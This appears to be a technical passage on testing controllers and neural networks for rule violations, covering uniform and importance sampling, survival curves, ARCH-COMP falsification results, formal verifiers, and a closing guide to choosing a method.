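Suppose a controller has one input between 0 and 1 and breaks its rule when the input is above 0.999, so p is 0.1%. A tester who suspects that high inputs cause violations draws uniformly from 0.9 to 1 instead of the full range. On average, one draw in a hundred is then a violation, and 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 2,995 draws from the full range. The sampling density between 0.9 and 1 is 10 instead of 1, so each violation counts as a tenth of a violation when estimating p.

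The estimate is too low if the controller also breaks the rule for inputs below 0.002. The true violation rate is then 0.3%, but the estimate settles at 0.1% because the tester never draws an input below 0.9. Drawing more samples shrinks the standard error without correcting the estimate, and the data contain no sign of the violations below 0.002.

Drawing half the samples from the original distribution fixes this. The density q is then 5.5 above 0.9 and 0.5 below it, so each violation has a weight of 0.18 above 0.9 and 2 below it. In 10,000 draws, the tester finds about 55 violations above 0.9 and 10 below it. Their weights add up to 10 + 20 = 30, which gives the correct rate of 0.3%.

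The weights become unreliable when there are many inputs, because a sample's weight is the product of one ratio per input if the inputs are drawn independently. If the square of each ratio averages only 1.1, the square of the weight averages 3.5 for 13 inputs and about 14,000 for 100. A few samples with very large weights then determine the estimate. This is why Webb and colleagues chose splitting over methods based on importance sampling.

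### Comparing a search with uniform sampling

The ACAS Xu example shows why researchers should compare a new search method with uniform sampling on the same problem. Most searches are random, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a method works. Researchers therefore repeat each search with a fixed budget and report the falsification rate, which is the share of runs that find a violation.

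They often add the mean number of samples used in successful runs. This can make a method look faster than it is, because it leaves out the runs that reached the sample limit without finding a violation. With a violation rate of 0.1% and a budget of 300 samples, uniform search succeeds in 26% of runs. Those runs take about 143 samples on average, while a search without a limit would average 1,000.

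Peltomäki and Porres suggest survival curves instead, which medical researchers use to show how long patients live after a treatment. Here the curve shows the share of runs that have not found a violation after t samples, so a better method has a curve that falls faster. The curve's height at the end of the budget is 100% minus the falsification rate. For uniform search, the expected curve is (1 − p)ᵗ, where p is the violation rate, so the curve can also be used to estimate p.

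Their own search tool, OGAN, is the guided search from the earlier comparison of uniform and Latin hypercube starts. It trains two neural networks while it runs, one to predict an input's margin and the other to produce inputs with low predicted margins. The table compares OGAN with a uniform start to uniform search, over 50 runs of up to 300 simulations each. The last two columns are calculated from the uniform results.

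| Benchmark | Uniform search | OGAN | Violation rate | Uniform samples for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet controller, stricter tolerance | 86% | 98% | about 0.66% | about 460 |
| Fuel control | 42% | 100% | about 0.18% | about 1,650 |
| Pacemaker | 32% | 92% | about 0.13% | about 2,300 |
| Magnet controller, looser tolerance | 0% | 24% | below 0.02% | over 15,000 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 0% | 36% | below 0.02% | over 15,000 |

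Under the stricter magnet rule, uniform search already succeeds in most runs, and the two methods' survival curves do not clearly differ (p-value 0.61). The test assumes independent runs, but both methods used the same random seeds for their first 75 samples, so it may understate OGAN's advantage.

The published confidence intervals shrink to a single point when every run succeeds or every run fails, which makes those results look more certain than they are. For 50 successes in 50 runs, the bound for a clean run shows only that the true falsification rate is at least 94%, with 95% confidence.

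Peltomäki and Porres excluded nine benchmarks that uniform search falsified in more than half of 50 runs with only 75 simulations each. These benchmarks all had violation rates above roughly 0.9%. A benchmark with five cars stayed in, although uniform search needed only 24 simulations on average. The rule makes sense for studying hard problems, but it makes uniform search look worse in the published results than it would across all the benchmarks.

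OGAN also takes longer than uniform search for the same number of samples, because it has to train its networks. A run on the stricter magnet rule took 188 seconds on average, compared with 122 for uniform search. For the F-16, whose simulations take less than a tenth of a second, it took 334 seconds compared with 25. Uniform search could have completed about 4,000 simulations in the time OGAN took to complete 300. The training time would hardly matter if each simulation took several minutes.

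### Competition results from 2025 and 2026

The benchmarks come from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test or verify models of machines. In its falsification category, each tool makes ten attempts to find a violation of each rule, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Of the 21 rules that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare, uniform search found violations in all ten attempts for 12 rules and in none for six.

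In the 2026 results, uniform search falsified the stricter magnet rule every time, averaging 38.6 simulations. Three competing tools also succeeded every time but needed 73, 198 and 367 on average. ARIsTEO averaged 25 but succeeded in only three of ten attempts. On a rule about a car's engine speed, uniform search needed an average of 7.6 simulations, fewer than any competing tool. On the looser magnet rule, uniform search found no violations in 15,000 simulations, while the best tool that year succeeded in nine of ten attempts.

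These figures imply a violation rate of about 2.6% for the stricter magnet rule, four times the rate in the experiment by Peltomäki and Porres. The shape of the inputs probably explains the difference, since Peltomäki and Porres used three constant segments, while this part of the competition lets participants choose the shape. Results for the gear rules differ even more. Peltomäki and Porres excluded these rules as too easy to falsify with constant segments, but in the competition's freer format, uniform search falsified the first-gear rule in only one of ten attempts. A result for a rule therefore applies only to the way the inputs were generated.

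Some tools build a fast model of the simulator and search that instead. FReaK, the strongest tool in 2025, fits a model with linear dynamics and calculates which input would bring the model closest to a violation. It falsified the looser magnet rule in about 31 simulations on average. Its results vary between editions of the competition. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that FReaK could not falsify the F-16 rule in 2024, although a search based on decision trees could. In 2025, FReaK falsified it in a single simulation every time. It did not enter in 2026.

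Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model to search for violations. The model receives the rule, the names of the inputs and the results of up to ten earlier simulations, and proposes the next input. Compared with the 2025 tools, it ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 rules. On six of them, its first proposed input caused a violation in every run. For the car's speed limit, it proposed full throttle and no braking, one of the 1,024 corners of the ten-input region. Uniform search never found a violation of that rule.

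The names of the inputs explain only some of this success. A smaller language model falsified a third magnet rule on its first attempt, even without being given any names or the rule. Uniform search never falsified this rule either. The model probably started with a simple input, such as one with every value at the middle or a limit of its range, which uniform sampling almost never produces. Trying a few such inputs by hand takes little effort.

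The language model had a smaller budget of 100 simulations per run. On the stricter magnet rule, it succeeded once in ten runs. Uniform search with the same budget would succeed in about 93% of runs, judging by its average of 38.6 simulations. On the car model, each proposal took about 82 seconds, while Peltomäki and Porres needed about half a second to simulate a similar model. The method is therefore useful mainly when simulations are slow and the inputs have a clear physical meaning.

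### When to use a formal verifier

A formal verifier is needed when a rule allows no exceptions. It is also worth trying when a long random test of a small network finds no violations. Kaulen and colleagues list many proofs that took about seven seconds in one group of small-network problems from the 2025 verification competition.

A verifier that works with estimated bounds has the opposite weakness to sampling, because it can fail to rule out violations that don't exist. The problem grows over a rollout. At each time step, the verifier encloses all reachable states in a simple shape that usually includes some unreachable ones, and the next step starts from this larger set. If each step makes the set 5% too wide, it is about 130 times too wide after 100 steps.

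In a 2025 quadcopter test, a million random simulations produced seven collisions with an obstacle, while the computed reachable set touched the obstacle at once. The collisions show that the controller is unsafe, at least in the simulator. The reachable set shows only that the verifier has not proved safety, because the set is an overestimate and could touch the obstacle even if the controller never crashed.

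They also give an estimated collision rate of 0.0007%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0003% to 0.0014%. At that rate, a test with 100,000 simulations would have had an even chance of finding no collisions, and one with 10,000 would have found none 93% of the time.

### Combining search and proof

The simplest way to combine search and proof is to search for violations first and attempt a proof afterwards, as the competition tool NNV does. Das and Mohalik recommend their search method for the first step.

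Running the verifier before sampling also helps. If it proves that 98% of the region is safe and can't decide about the rest, every violation must lie in the remaining 2%. Sampling uniformly from only that part takes a fiftieth as many samples as sampling the whole region. Finding any violation shows that the region is unsafe. If none is found, the bound on the violation rate across the whole region is 50 times lower than the same number of samples from the whole region would give.

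*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) combines the two during training. The network is trained to mark the states from which a machine can stay safe. Each state it marks must be safe, and the next state must be marked too. Earlier training methods looked for violations by following the slope of the network's output from a few starting points. This searches only the area near those points, and when it misses the violations that exist, training moves on to the computationally demanding verifier too early.

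Clement and colleagues first check random states for violations and train a set of decision trees on the results. The trees divide the space into boxes, and the method lists the boxes that probably contain violations. It then samples those boxes, checks each sample exactly and retrains the network on the confirmed violations. Once no new violations turn up for a while, a formal verifier either proves that none remain or returns another. Safe states in a listed box merely waste some samples, but missing a region of violations is more serious. The trees can easily miss very small regions because they learn from random samples, so the method still depends on the verifier.

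Certification took less time on every benchmark, and the certified regions were generally larger. A physical model race car that used the certificate as a safety filter broke no safety rules on a previously unseen track. The proof covers a neural network that approximates the car's motion, so it applies to the real car only as far as the approximation is accurate.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes the Alignment Research Center's more ambitious goal of replacing sampling with an analysis of the network's structure. The Center, a research organisation, wants to estimate how often an AI model would produce a catastrophic output. If such an output required three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ draws. Knowing the structure would make it possible to estimate the three probabilities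 separately, with about three million draws in total.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on which violation rates uniform sampling can reach in the available time. The table assumes one hour on one machine.

| Time per sample | Samples in an hour | Smallest rate found with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Half a microsecond (small network, in batches) | 7.2 billion | 0.00000004% |
| 1 millisecond | 3.6 million | 0.00008% |
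| 1 second | 3,600 | 0.08% |
| 10 seconds | 360 | 0.8% |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 39% |

1. Try a few simple inputs, such as the middle of the region and, with up to about 17 inputs, all its corners. Then run a uniform test. If the expected violation rate is above the limit in the table, no other search is needed.
2. If the test is clean and the rule concerns single decisions of a small network, run a formal verifier, especially if the rule allows no exceptions. Networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs are usually within reach. More inputs and larger networks make it more likely that the verifier runs out of time.
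3. If the verifier can't decide, divide the region, discard the parts it proves safe and sample the others.
4. If samples are too slow for a uniform test, as with most rollouts, use a guided search. Look at the margins from a pilot run first. If they take only a few different values, write a better score or model the simulator's outputs directly. Keep about a quarter of the budget for uniform samples.
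5. If the task requires the violation rate and it is below about 10⁻⁶, use multilevel splitting, which copes with many inputs. Use importance sampling only when there are few inputs and the likely failure areas are known, and draw half the samples from the original distribution.
6. If nothing turns up, calculate the upper limit on the violation rate from the uniform samples alone. Report the guided search separately, with its score, its budget and the number of restarts.
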